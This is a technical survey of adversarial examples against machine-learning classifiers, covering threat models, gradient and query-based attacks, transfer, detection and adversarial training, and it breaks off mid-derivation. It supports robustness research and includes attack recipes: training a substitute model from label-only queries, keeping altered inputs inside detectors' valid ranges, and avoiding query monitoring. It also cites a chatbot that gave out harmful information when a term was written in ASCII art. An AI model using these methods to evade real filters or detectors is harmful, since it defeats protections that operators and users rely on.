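# Adversarial samples and attacker strength: generation, transfer and detection

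## Adversarial samples and the attacker's capability

An adversarial sample is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, a spammer writes "che@p" instead of "cheap" and the message passes the filter, or a researcher changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see and an image classifier misidentifies the object. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the more common term "adversarial example" for a modified test sample that causes a deployed model to misclassify or misbehave. Unlike poisoning, which corrupts the training data, this attack leaves the model unchanged.

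Research on adversarial samples began before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when researchers first showed that changing a few words could get spam past linear filters while keeping the message readable. About ten years later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a deep network's answer. They expected visible changes to the background or the object's shape, but found changes that people could hardly see. The field inherited different ideas of a good attack from the two groups, because the spam researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could get past a filter and Szegedy's group wanted to know how unstable a network was.

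### Inputs, scores and distances

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers called features (such as pixel values or word counts), and assigns it a class. It computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the class. The loss, which training reduces and an attacker tries to increase, measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The input gradient lists how fast the loss or the score changes as each feature changes, so an attacker can use it to choose which features to change and in which direction.

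Researchers measure the size of an alteration with a norm. L0 counts the features that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The choice of norm matters because a model that withstands small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

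A budget alone rarely describes what an attacker can submit. The feasible set is all the altered inputs the attacker could really submit, given the budget and the rules of the domain. Malware, for example, must still work after it is altered, so an attacker can safely add code that never runs but cannot freely delete existing code. Biggio and Roli express this as a rule that some feature values may only increase. The usual distance measures are a poor guide to the feasible set for text. NIST cites a chatbot that censored a forbidden term in plain English but supplied the harmful information when the term was written as ASCII art.

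### What an attacker wants and has

The attacker's goal can be untargeted, where any wrong output counts, or targeted, where only one chosen wrong output counts. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the untargeted goal as C(x′) ≠ y and the targeted goal as C(x′) = y*, where C is the classifier, x′ is the adversarial sample, y is the true class and y* is the chosen wrong class. The targeted goal is harder because every sample that meets it also meets the untargeted goal, but not the reverse. Biggio and Roli call the untargeted goal "error-generic" and the targeted goal "error-specific", because older security papers use "targeted" for an attack on a particular user.

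In their scheme, the attacker's knowledge has four parts: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four for the target model, the one they want to fool. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and usually most of the rest, and grey-box attackers fall in between. An attacker who lacks the parameters can collect similar data, train their own model, called a surrogate, and attack that instead. Biggio and Roli object to the idea that any attacker works with zero knowledge. For example, someone who adds dead code to a program must at least know that the detector analyses the code itself, because dead code would not affect a detector that runs the program and monitors its behaviour.

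An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the target model, but the same terms are sometimes used for both. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images before classification, a "black-box" attacker does not know that the defence exists but may still use the classifier's gradients. Most other authors would call this a white-box attacker on an undefended model. The terms are clearer if "white-box" and "black-box" refer only to knowledge of the target model, and "detector-aware" describes an attacker who knows that a detector is in place and takes it into account.

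Queries and computation also limit the attacker. A query is an input that the attacker sends to the target to read its answer, which may be a full set of scores or only the final label. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the number of queries, computing resources and available time as limits alongside the attacker's level of knowledge. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) has a similar scheme of knowledge, constraints and computational effort. In the broad sense, attacker capability covers knowledge of the target, permitted changes to the input, queries and computation. Biggio and Roli use the term more narrowly, for the permitted changes to the data.

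These resources cannot be ranked on a single scale. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) tests an attacker with full knowledge, an attacker who builds samples on a surrogate, and an attacker who can only query the target and searches at random within the budget. The paper notes that an attacker who knows the target resists direct gradient attacks has a reason to build samples on an ordinary surrogate instead. A fully informed attacker may therefore choose the method of a less informed one.

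A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that one is necessary because, without it, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Attack results need a threat model too. They are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial samples that achieve the attacker's goal on a given model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, warns that these rates are meaningless without a threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones.

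### A linear example

Take a filter with three features and the score

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.5,

where a positive score means "malicious". The attacker starts from the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). Its score is 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the filter blocks it.

The gradient of a linear score is the same at every input and equals the list of weights, here (2, −1, 1). To reduce the score, the attacker lowers the two features with positive weights and raises the one with the negative weight. Under an L∞ budget every feature can move by ε, so the score falls by at most (2 + 1 + 1)ε = 4ε. At ε = 0.1 the altered input is (0.4, 0.3, 0) and lies exactly on the boundary. At ε = 0.15 it is (0.35, 0.35, −0.05), the score is −0.2, and the filter lets it through.

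The answer depends on which changes the attacker may make. An attacker who may change only the first feature moves the score by 2 points per unit of change and needs a change of more than 0.2 to cross the decision boundary. If the features must stay between 0 and 1, as scaled pixel values do, the third feature can fall only to 0, and the budget of 0.15 yields a score of −0.15 instead of −0.2.

Spreading the filter's weights evenly can also help, but only against attackers with certain capabilities. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) describe a measure called weight evenness in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*. They reason that a filter with evenly spread weights forces the attacker to alter more features. Suppose the three weights in the example were all 4/3 in size, keeping the total at 4 and the starting score at 0.4. The attacker who can change only one feature would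 then have to move it by more than 0.3 instead of 0.2, but the attacker who can change every feature would still have to move each by just over 0.1.

#### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can stop just past ε = 0.1, as soon as the score changes sign, or use the whole budget and reach a score of −0.2. The first input is a minimum-distance sample, made with the smallest change that alters the class. The second is a maximum-confidence sample, in which the wrong class wins by as much as possible within the budget. The attacker can also aim between the two by setting a confidence margin, κ, which is how far the wrong class must outscore the others before the attack stops. With κ = 0.1, the attack in the example ends at ε = 0.125.

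Szegedy's group looked for minimum-distance samples, which suit a study of how unstable a network is. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion attacks (their name for attacks that alter a model's input at test time) is that adversarial samples should be minimally perturbed. A real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary if larger changes are allowed. Attackers may also go further to fool models they cannot inspect. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes it as widely acknowledged that higher-confidence samples are more likely to fool such models, though they require larger modifications.

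#### The security evaluation curve

At each budget, an attack on a single input either succeeds or fails. To evaluate a model, Biggio and Roli attack many inputs and plot a security evaluation curve, which shows the model's performance as the attacker's capability, the permitted amount of manipulation, increases. Suppose the filter above blocks five malicious inputs with invented scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2, and the features may take any value. An attacker who may change every feature gets an input through once ε exceeds a quarter of its score. If the attacker may change only the first feature, ε must exceed half the score.

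| Budget ε | Still blocked when all features may change | Still blocked when only the first may change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.12 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.18 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 40% |

Each column is one curve. An average hides most of this information. Zhang and colleagues measure hardness of evasion as the average minimum change needed, which is 0.16 here for the attacker who may move every feature. Yet three of the five inputs already get through at that budget. The full set of minimum distances preserves the whole curve, because the share of inputs with a minimum distance above ε is exactly the curve's height at ε. Scionis and colleagues build their curves from minimum-distance attacks in this way, so the two kinds of sample are less opposed in practice than the 2017 criticism suggests.

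Their results also show that testing at a single budget is not enough to rank defences, because one that leads at a small budget can trail at a larger one. They tested 30 published defences for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. When they changed ε from the usual benchmark value, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places in the L∞ ranking.

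### Two meanings of a stronger attack

The phrase "attack strength" has no settled meaning. Biggio and Roli use it for the permitted amount of perturbation. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) uses "strength" for the number of queries, which it lists separately from the budget ε. Elsewhere, strength means optimisation effort, or how fully an attack exploits a fixed capability, for example by taking more gradient steps or restarting from several points.

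The filter illustrates the difference between capability and effort. Suppose the budget is 0.15 and the attack moves every feature by 0.05 per step. The score is 0.2 after one step, 0 after two and −0.2 after three. A fourth step changes nothing because the budget is used up. If the budget doubles to 0.3 but the attack still stops after three steps, the score is still −0.2, because the attacker must take more steps to use the extra capability. An evaluator who stopped after one step would wrongly report that the filter withstands a budget of 0.15.

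That mistake is easy to make with real networks, because nobody can compute exactly the smallest change that fools them. As Scionis and colleagues explain, every attack returns a distance at least as large as the true minimum, so a high measured accuracy may come from a good defence or from a poor attack. They measure effort in passes through the model, forward to get the scores and backward to get the gradient, and compare sets of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. For one ImageNet defence under L2, going from 4,000 to 12,000 passes closed about half of the remaining gap to the best result of their whole pool of attacks. They call these passes "queries", which can be confused with queries to a commercial service. A query to a service reaches the service's logs, whereas a backward pass requires the model's parameters, and no outsider sees it when it runs on the attacker's own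 machine.

Capability and effort need not affect transfer to other models in the same way. A larger budget lets the attacker push a sample well past the surrogate's boundary, where it may still be on the wrong side if the target's boundary lies somewhat differently. More steps within a fixed budget fit the sample more closely to the surrogate, including quirks that the target may not share. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this danger with a schematic drawing of an irregular surrogate. In the drawing, the attack climbs to a local peak of the loss that exists only in that model, and the resulting sample fails even against the same kind of classifier trained on other data. A sample from a smoother surrogate succeeds against both. However, they also report that restarting the attack from different points, which takes more computation but no extra budget, improves transfer because it helps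 the search escape poor local peaks.

These kinds of attacker strength also affect detection differently. A larger perturbation budget produces larger changes in the submitted input, which an observer could detect. Extra queries leave a record at the target, but extra computation on a surrogate does not. That computation affects the final input only by changing which point the attacker chooses from the same feasible set.

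### Measuring transfer and detection

Transferability is the degree to which samples made on a surrogate also fool the target. The measure is the attack success rate on the target, over samples that the attacker made without it. Let the filter g be the surrogate, and let the target be a second filter that weighs the third feature the other way:

h(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 0.45.

The original input scores 0.25 on h, so the target blocks it too. The boundary sample (0.4, 0.3, 0) scores 0.05 and stays blocked, while the maximum-confidence sample (0.35, 0.35, −0.05) scores −0.05 and gets through. The attack lowers h by only 2ε instead of 4ε because the change to the third feature raises h, but the maximum-confidence sample's larger budget makes up for this. If the two filters' weights had differed in this way on more features, no budget would have been large enough.

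Detectability is how well a specified observer can tell an attack from normal use. The true positive rate is the share of attacks the observer flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags by mistake. Most detectors output a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

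A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. The operator gets 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. The true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate is therefore often a better measure of practical usefulness than the AUROC.

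Three kinds of observer matter, and each uses different evidence. A detector of single inputs examines one submission at a time. In the example, if legitimate features lie between 0 and 1, a simple range check catches (0.35, 0.35, −0.05) because its third value is negative. An attacker who knows about the detector keeps that feature at 0, accepts a weaker score of −0.15 on the surrogate, and passes the check. The corrected sample scores −0.1 on h, so in this case the change also helps the transfer. More sophisticated detectors reject inputs far from the training data.

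Query monitoring, which Biggio and Roli list under the detection of probing attacks, checks the sequence of submissions from one user for signs of probing. It provides a lot of evidence if the attacker searches by trial and error on the target, but almost none if the attacker does all the work on a surrogate and submits one finished sample.

The last observer is a person, for whom two measurements are easy to confuse: whether people notice that someone has altered the input, and whether they still name its correct class. NIST refers to the second when it describes images that humans still recognise while the model fails. A spam message full of misspellings, for example, looks odd to any reader but remains readable.

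A larger perturbation budget can make an adversarial image easier for a person to notice but harder for a detector to reject. Biggio and Roli describe a test on the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot that had learned to recognise 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. One version of the system rejected images whose features inside the network lay far from those of the training examples. This helped only when the L2 budget was small. At larger budgets, the features of an altered image became indistinguishable from those of the attacker's target class, so the system no longer rejected it. The alteration was imperceptible to the human eye at small budgets and became barely visible only at large ones.

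## How generation methods use what the attacker has

Almost every method of making adversarial samples is an attempt to solve one optimisation problem. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write the untargeted version as

x_adv = arg max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ within distance ε of x,

where f is the classifier, L is the loss and y is the true class. In words, the attacker wants the permitted input on which the model does worst. A targeted attacker minimises the loss for the chosen wrong class instead. Where a domain has its own rules, as malware does, the search covers the feasible set instead of everything within ε. An attacker who wants a minimum-distance sample turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change δ that makes f(x + δ) differ from y.

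An attacker cannot find adversarial samples by trying every possible input. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) point out that M features with K possible values each give K^M inputs, or 256^784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image with 256 grey levels. The attacker therefore needs some information about how to change an input, and their access to the target model determines where that information comes from.

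| Access to the target model | What it reveals about a chosen input | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The exact gradient | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner |
| Scores for all classes | The value of the loss | Gradient estimation, random search |
| Final label only | Which side of the boundary it lies on | Boundary search, training a substitute |
| No queries | Nothing | White-box attack on a surrogate |

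### Full knowledge: following the gradient

With the parameters in hand, the attacker can compute the gradient ∇L at any input. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly L(x) + δ·∇L(x). Under an L∞ budget, this sum is largest when every feature moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. That gives the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇L(x)).

On the linear filter g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, one FGSM step is the best possible attack under an L∞ limit, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, treat the choice of norm as an interchangeable layer of the attack. This layer takes the gradient's signs for L∞, scales the gradient to length one for L2, or keeps only its largest entry for L0. The input that scored 0.4 on this filter needs an L2 change of about 0.16 to reach the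 boundary.

Deep networks are not linear, and a single long step can overshoot. Take a curved score

s(a, b) = 0.3 − a − b + 8ab,

where a and b are the changes to two features and a negative score gets the input through. The score starts at 0.3 and its gradient is (−1, −1), so FGSM with a budget of 0.3 raises both features by 0.3. The score there is 0.42, which is worse for the attacker than doing nothing.

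The iterative version, I-FGSM, divides the budget into T steps of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t))).

Clipping moves any feature that has exceeded the budget back to its edge. With steps of 0.1 on the curved score, the attack reaches a score of 0.18 at (0.1, 0.1) and 0.22 at (0.2, 0.2). The gradient then points back toward (0.1, 0.1), so the attack alternates between these two points and never succeeds.

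Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget. Suppose it starts at (0.15, 0.05). The gradient there is (−0.6, 0.2), so the attack raises a and lowers b. The score is 0 after one step and −0.21 after two, and the input gets through. All three attacks had the same knowledge and budget, and differed only in optimisation effort and starting point.

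Attacking an ordinary network takes little computation. Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 1,000 images with an L∞ budget of 16/255, which means each pixel value could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of the images and ten steps of I-FGSM on 99.6%. Targeted attacks are harder, and the same benchmark allows 300 steps for them instead of ten.

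The momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

g_{t+1} = μ·g_t + ∇L(x_t)/‖∇L(x_t)‖₁,
x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α·sign(g_{t+1})).

The decay factor μ sets how much of the running total of past gradients MI-FGSM keeps at each step. Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel is 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3 over three steps. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up again. With μ = 1 the running totals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so MI-FGSM moves it up each time. Momentum is meant to make samples transfer better, since I-FGSM's success rate on the ResNet-50 itself was already 99.9%. Momentum can also make an attack worse. On the curved score, starting from the original input with μ = 1, it carries the attack past the dip to FGSM's bad answer of 0.42.

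### The Carlini-Wagner objective and its margin

The methods above fix a budget and use as much of it as they can. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner instead combined distance and misclassification in one quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖₂² + c·max(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i, −κ).

Here Z_i is the network's score for class i on the altered input, before the network converts scores to probabilities. The first term increases with the distance from the original input. The second falls as the highest wrong-class score approaches the correct class's score, and stops falling once it exceeds that score by κ. If the correct class scores 4.0 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 3.2, the bracket equals 0.8. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling when the two scores are equal, so the result is a minimum-distance sample.

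The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. For the linear filter, with g in place of the difference in scores, an attacker using c = 0.1 stops at a score of 0.1, because going further would increase the distance term more than it would reduce the score term. The filter still blocks the input at that score. Reaching the boundary takes c = 0.133, and reaching a margin of κ = 0.1 takes c = 0.167. On a deep network the attacker cannot calculate the right value and has to repeat the whole attack with different ones. This search takes a lot of computation, which, as Sheatsley and colleagues point out, the usual distance-based comparisons do not measure.

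Using raw scores also protects the attack against a common failure. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on probabilities. If three classes have raw scores of 10, 8 and 6, the network gives the first a probability of 0.87, and the slope of the loss with respect to its raw score is about 0.13. If all the scores are ten times larger, the network makes the same decisions and is no more robust, but the slope shrinks to about two billionths. Rounding can turn that into zero, which leaves a PGD attack with no gradient to follow. The gap between the raw scores doesn't vanish in this way.

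### AutoAttack as a standard amount of effort

An evaluator can choose the wrong step size, number of steps or c. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to standardise the attack effort at a fixed budget. It combines four attacks, and a model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size according to their progress. One uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses the gap between the raw scores of the correct class and its best rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. The third attack, FAB, looks for a minimum-distance sample by moving towards an estimate of the boundary and then stepping back towards the original. The last, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients, so it can still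 work where a defence has made the gradients useless. The only setting to choose is the number of iterations.

*LAS-AT*, a 2022 paper by Jia, Zhang and colleagues on training robust models, supports mixing objectives by showing that more steps could not make up for a poor one. It reports attacks on seven published defences on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. GAIRAT did best against ten-step PGD, keeping 60.64% accuracy. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 lowered that by only 1.9 points, which looks like convergence. But the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 45.57%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 40.30%, the lowest of the seven.

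AutoAttack gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) reports a higher attack success rate than AutoAttack in 95 of 105 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with an average speed-up of 38 times in forward passes and 16 times in backward passes. This count doesn't measure how much the success rates differed, but it does mean that accuracy under AutoAttack usually overstates a model's true robustness.

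### No parameters: training a substitute

An attacker who can see only the target's labels has no gradient to follow. Papernot and colleagues got round this by training their own network to imitate the target. Earlier work had trained such surrogates on independently collected data, but these attackers had no large dataset either. They made one as follows:

1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
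2. Choose a network architecture that suits the task.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
5. For each input x, create a new one at x + λ·sign(J), where J is the gradient of the substitute's output for the class that the target assigned. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

Step 5 moves each input in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, so the new queries fall where the boundary is likely to be. Random noise did not work, probably because noisy images look nothing like the inputs that the target handles. The goal is to copy the target's boundaries with few queries, and the substitute need not be especially accurate. The substitute's architecture had relatively little effect on the attack's success.

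Each round doubles the set, so six rounds starting from 100 images give 6,400 inputs to label. After that, the attacker runs FGSM or any other white-box method on the substitute and needs no further queries, however many samples they make. The first target was MetaMind, a company that hosted image classifiers, and its network misclassified 84.24% of the samples. The approach also evades defences that work by hiding or flattening the target's gradients, since the attacker never uses those gradients.

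### Querying the target directly

The attacker can instead search on the target itself, and the number of queries this takes depends heavily on what the target returns. A score-based attacker sees a score for every class. On the linear filter, this attacker queries the original input and gets 0.4, then raises the first feature by 0.1 and gets 0.6. The score rose by 0.2 for a change of 0.1, so the first weight is 2. One more query for each of the other two features reveals the remaining weights, so after four queries the score-based attacker knows as much as the white-box one.

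A decision-based attacker sees only "blocked" or "passed". They can lower the first feature until the input passes, then repeatedly halve the interval between the last blocked value and the first that passed. Nine halvings narrow an interval of 0.5 to less than 0.001. Doing this for all three features takes about 30 queries if the attacker guesses the right directions. The three boundary points this yields are enough to determine this filter's boundary, but not the size of its scores.

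Images have too many features for either approach. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient a feature at a time would take over 150,000 queries. Some later score-based methods test random directions that change many pixels at once and combine the results into an estimated gradient. Others do not estimate a gradient. Square Attack, for example, changes random square patches and keeps a change only if it helps the attack.

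Decision-based methods for images usually start with an image that the target already assigns to the desired wrong class, because an attacker who sees only the label can't measure progress until it changes. The attacker then moves this image towards the original to make the difference small, while keeping it on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Score-based attacks typically start with the original image and alter it until it becomes adversarial.

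*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. When the attacker sees all the scores, existing attacks find many untargeted samples in fewer than 100 queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best score-based attacks succeeded almost every time, while the best label-only attack the paper cites succeeded 20% of the time.

### Comparing black-box attacks at equal access

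These figures are useful only if the attackers being compared have the same resources, and Suya and colleagues found that in published comparisons they often did not. Their paper classifies attackers by whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final input, how detailed the target's answers are, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has.

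Several realistic combinations had attracted little research. Many commercial services return scores only for the most likely classes, but just one attack in the survey was designed for this case. The researchers adapted Square Attack to an even narrower case, a targeted attack with access to only the top score. The adapted attack clearly beat the earlier specialised method but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label. The extra score cannot make an attacker less capable, since they can ignore it, but it helps only if the algorithm uses it well, and these methods did not.

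In another test, the attacker could see all the scores and also had four surrogate models. An earlier paper had introduced a method called ODS-RGF for this situation and shown that it beat Square Attack, but Square Attack made no use of the surrogates. Suya's group gave Square Attack a simple way to use them: make samples on the surrogates first, and query the target only for the images that fail to transfer.

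| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed about a tenth as many queries as the method previously claimed to be state of the art. But its attacker also had four surrogate models, so the lower query count does not mean the attacker was weaker.

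Comparisons of attacks should also account for computation. Researchers usually run all transfer attacks for the same number of iterations, although one iteration can take much longer in some attacks than in others. When Suya's group ran targeted attacks on DenseNet201, another standard classifier, for 100 iterations instead of the customary 40, most of them improved. The group then gave every attack 30 minutes per batch of images. MIDI-FGSM, a version of MI-FGSM that randomly varies the image before computing each gradient, had looked slightly worse than SMI-FGSM at equal iterations, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better at equal time. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% once it had run for long enough.

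The attacker still has to decide when to stop optimising. In these tests, the samples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards, so an attacker who stopped at the first success on a surrogate would have lost most of the benefit. Against a target hardened by training on adversarial samples, however, untargeted success peaked after about ten iterations, and further iterations were useless or harmful even though the loss on the surrogate kept increasing. The attacker could not tell from any measurement on the surrogate whether continuing would help.

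Weak comparisons remain a problem. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested transfer attacks under common settings and again found published methods that did not beat established baselines.

### Estimating the worst-case attacker

A single attack may be an unreliable guide to what an attacker could achieve, so one response is to try many. Sheatsley and colleagues broke eight known white-box attacks down into interchangeable parts: four loss functions, three ways of weighting features, three norms, four optimisers, an optional random start and an optional change of variables that keeps pixels within their valid range. These parts combine into 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

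They ran each attack on seven datasets: three of images, two of network traffic, one of phishing websites and one of malware. To rank the attacks, they constructed the Pareto ensemble, an imaginary attacker who picks the most damaging attack at each budget. Suppose attack A leaves a model with 60%, 40% and 30% accuracy at three increasing budgets, while attack B leaves it with 80%, 35% and 5%. The ensemble uses A at the first budget and B at the other two, which gives 60%, 35% and 5%. They scored each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the ensemble's, with a smaller area ranking higher. In this example, B ranks higher overall, although A is the better choice for an attacker with a small budget.

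None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget, so the worst-case attacker is a mixture. This mixture is still an estimate, because it covers only the attacks in the pool and uses the same attack on all images at a given budget. Picking the best attack for each image, as AutoAttack does, could only make it stronger.

Some of the new combinations outperformed known attacks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best L2 attack needed half the budget of the Carlini-Wagner attack to push accuracy below 1%, and 68 L2 attacks beat Carlini-Wagner. The best L∞ attack needed only 8% less budget than the best known one. Under this measure, FAB and a related method, DeepFool, counted as failures because they never got accuracy below 1%, even though they removed most of it with almost no budget. The area score was meant to correct this kind of distortion.

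The study's main finding is that the ranking of attacks depends on the conditions:

- **Norm:** Attacks that ranked highly under one norm often ranked poorly under another, especially between L0 and L∞.
- **Computation:** The researchers added running time to the cost of a sample, with a weight from 0 to 2. This changed the L0 ranking considerably but left the L∞ ranking almost the same.
- **Data:** Under L∞, the ranking on MNIST carried over almost perfectly to pictures of clothing, and the ranking on one network-traffic dataset carried over to the other. No ranking carried over to CIFAR-10.
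- **Training of the target:** The ten best L2 attacks on an ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a model trained to resist attack.

The last result is the strongest evidence against the idea of a generally strong attack, because the attacker's capability and the data were the same. Sheatsley's group also ran 1,690 statistical comparisons of individual parts and traced some of the reversals to the loss function. On the hardened CIFAR-10 model, cross-entropy beat AutoAttack's ratio loss in 96% of paired comparisons, 45 points more often than on the ordinary model. The group suggests this is because the defender had trained the hardened model on samples made with cross-entropy. Other objectives succeeded against GAIRAT, which is also a hardened model, so this is not a general rule for choosing a loss.

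All these attacks were white-box and untargeted, and none enforced domain rules. The malware and network traffic results therefore concern lists of feature values, some of which may not correspond to any working program or real connection.

### Matching the attack to a model in training

Defenders also use generation methods in adversarial training, where they make adversarial samples throughout training and teach the model to classify them correctly. They usually use PGD with a fixed budget. The same attack may be too strong for the model early in training and too weak later. The model can then overfit, so that its accuracy keeps rising on adversarial versions of the training images but falls on adversarial versions of new images.

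A simple remedy is to give each training image its own budget. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a rule that raises an image's budget by a fixed amount if the model would withstand the larger attack, and lowers it by the same amount if the model fails at the current one. Hard images end up with small budgets, so training pushes the model less strongly to memorise them.

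*Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) limits the loss instead of the distance. The attack aims for a given loss and uses whatever budget it needs to get there. As a rough illustration, in the linear filter, an input that starts at a score of 0.4 needs an L∞ budget of 0.15 to reach a target of −0.2, and one that starts at 0.8 needs 0.25. As the model becomes more robust, the same target requires larger changes, so the budget grows without a schedule. The target plays much the same role as κ in the Carlini-Wagner objective. The paper reports that the method improves robustness and avoids overfitting, and that the defender can trade accuracy on normal images against robustness by choosing the loss level.

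In LAS-AT, a second neural network, called the strategy network, picks a PGD budget from 3/255 to 15/255, a step size and between 3 and 15 steps for each image. Jia and colleagues train it by trial and error because the number of steps is a whole number and has no gradient. The strategy network gets a higher reward when the resulting sample fools the model, when learning from that sample makes the model more robust to a standard ten-step attack, and when the model still does well on unaltered images. Early in training it chose budgets across the whole range, and by the end it mostly chose large ones.

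The method can be added to existing forms of adversarial training, such as TRADES, which balances robustness against ordinary accuracy, and AWP, which perturbs the model's weights as well as its inputs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 for models trained with the fixed attack and with the learned one.

| Dataset | Training method | Fixed attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
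| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.69% | 53.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 53.40% | 54.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 53.90% | 55.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 28.86% | 30.77% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AWP | 17.34% | 18.42% |

The gains are consistent but small, between 0.75 and 1.91 points. With AWP on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 85.57% to 87.74%. In a test on a smaller network, training took 365 minutes instead of 261.

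Jia's group also compared LAS-AT, which learns attack strength, with three earlier methods in which researchers had designed the progression from weak to strong attacks by hand. Against 20-step PGD, the earlier methods kept between 46% and 50% accuracy and LAS-AT kept 55.61%. But in another of the group's experiments, ordinary PGD training with a fixed budget reached 55.08% when the defender stopped training early to avoid overfitting. The training settings differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that early stopping alone may provide much of the benefit of a good schedule.

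Later work on evaluation gives another reason to be cautious about gains of this size. The 2025 attack that usually beats AutoAttack could lower the figures in both columns of the table, possibly by different amounts. All the figures also come from a single budget, and Scionis and colleagues found in 2026 that published defences rank differently when the budget changes. A learned attack that favours budgets of up to 15/255 during training might help more at larger test budgets than at 8/255, or less at smaller ones.

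## What theory predicts about knowledge, transfer and detection

An attacker who works on a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's. Demontis and colleagues derive the resulting loss in attack strength, which depends on the angle between the two gradients.

### Gradient size and alignment

They measure transfer by the target's loss on a sample made without it, not by whether the target's label changes. Write ∇ℓ for the gradient of the target's loss at the original input and ∇ℓ̂ for the gradient of the surrogate's. If the loss is roughly linear near that input, a change δ raises the target's loss by

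Δℓ ≈ δ·∇ℓ.

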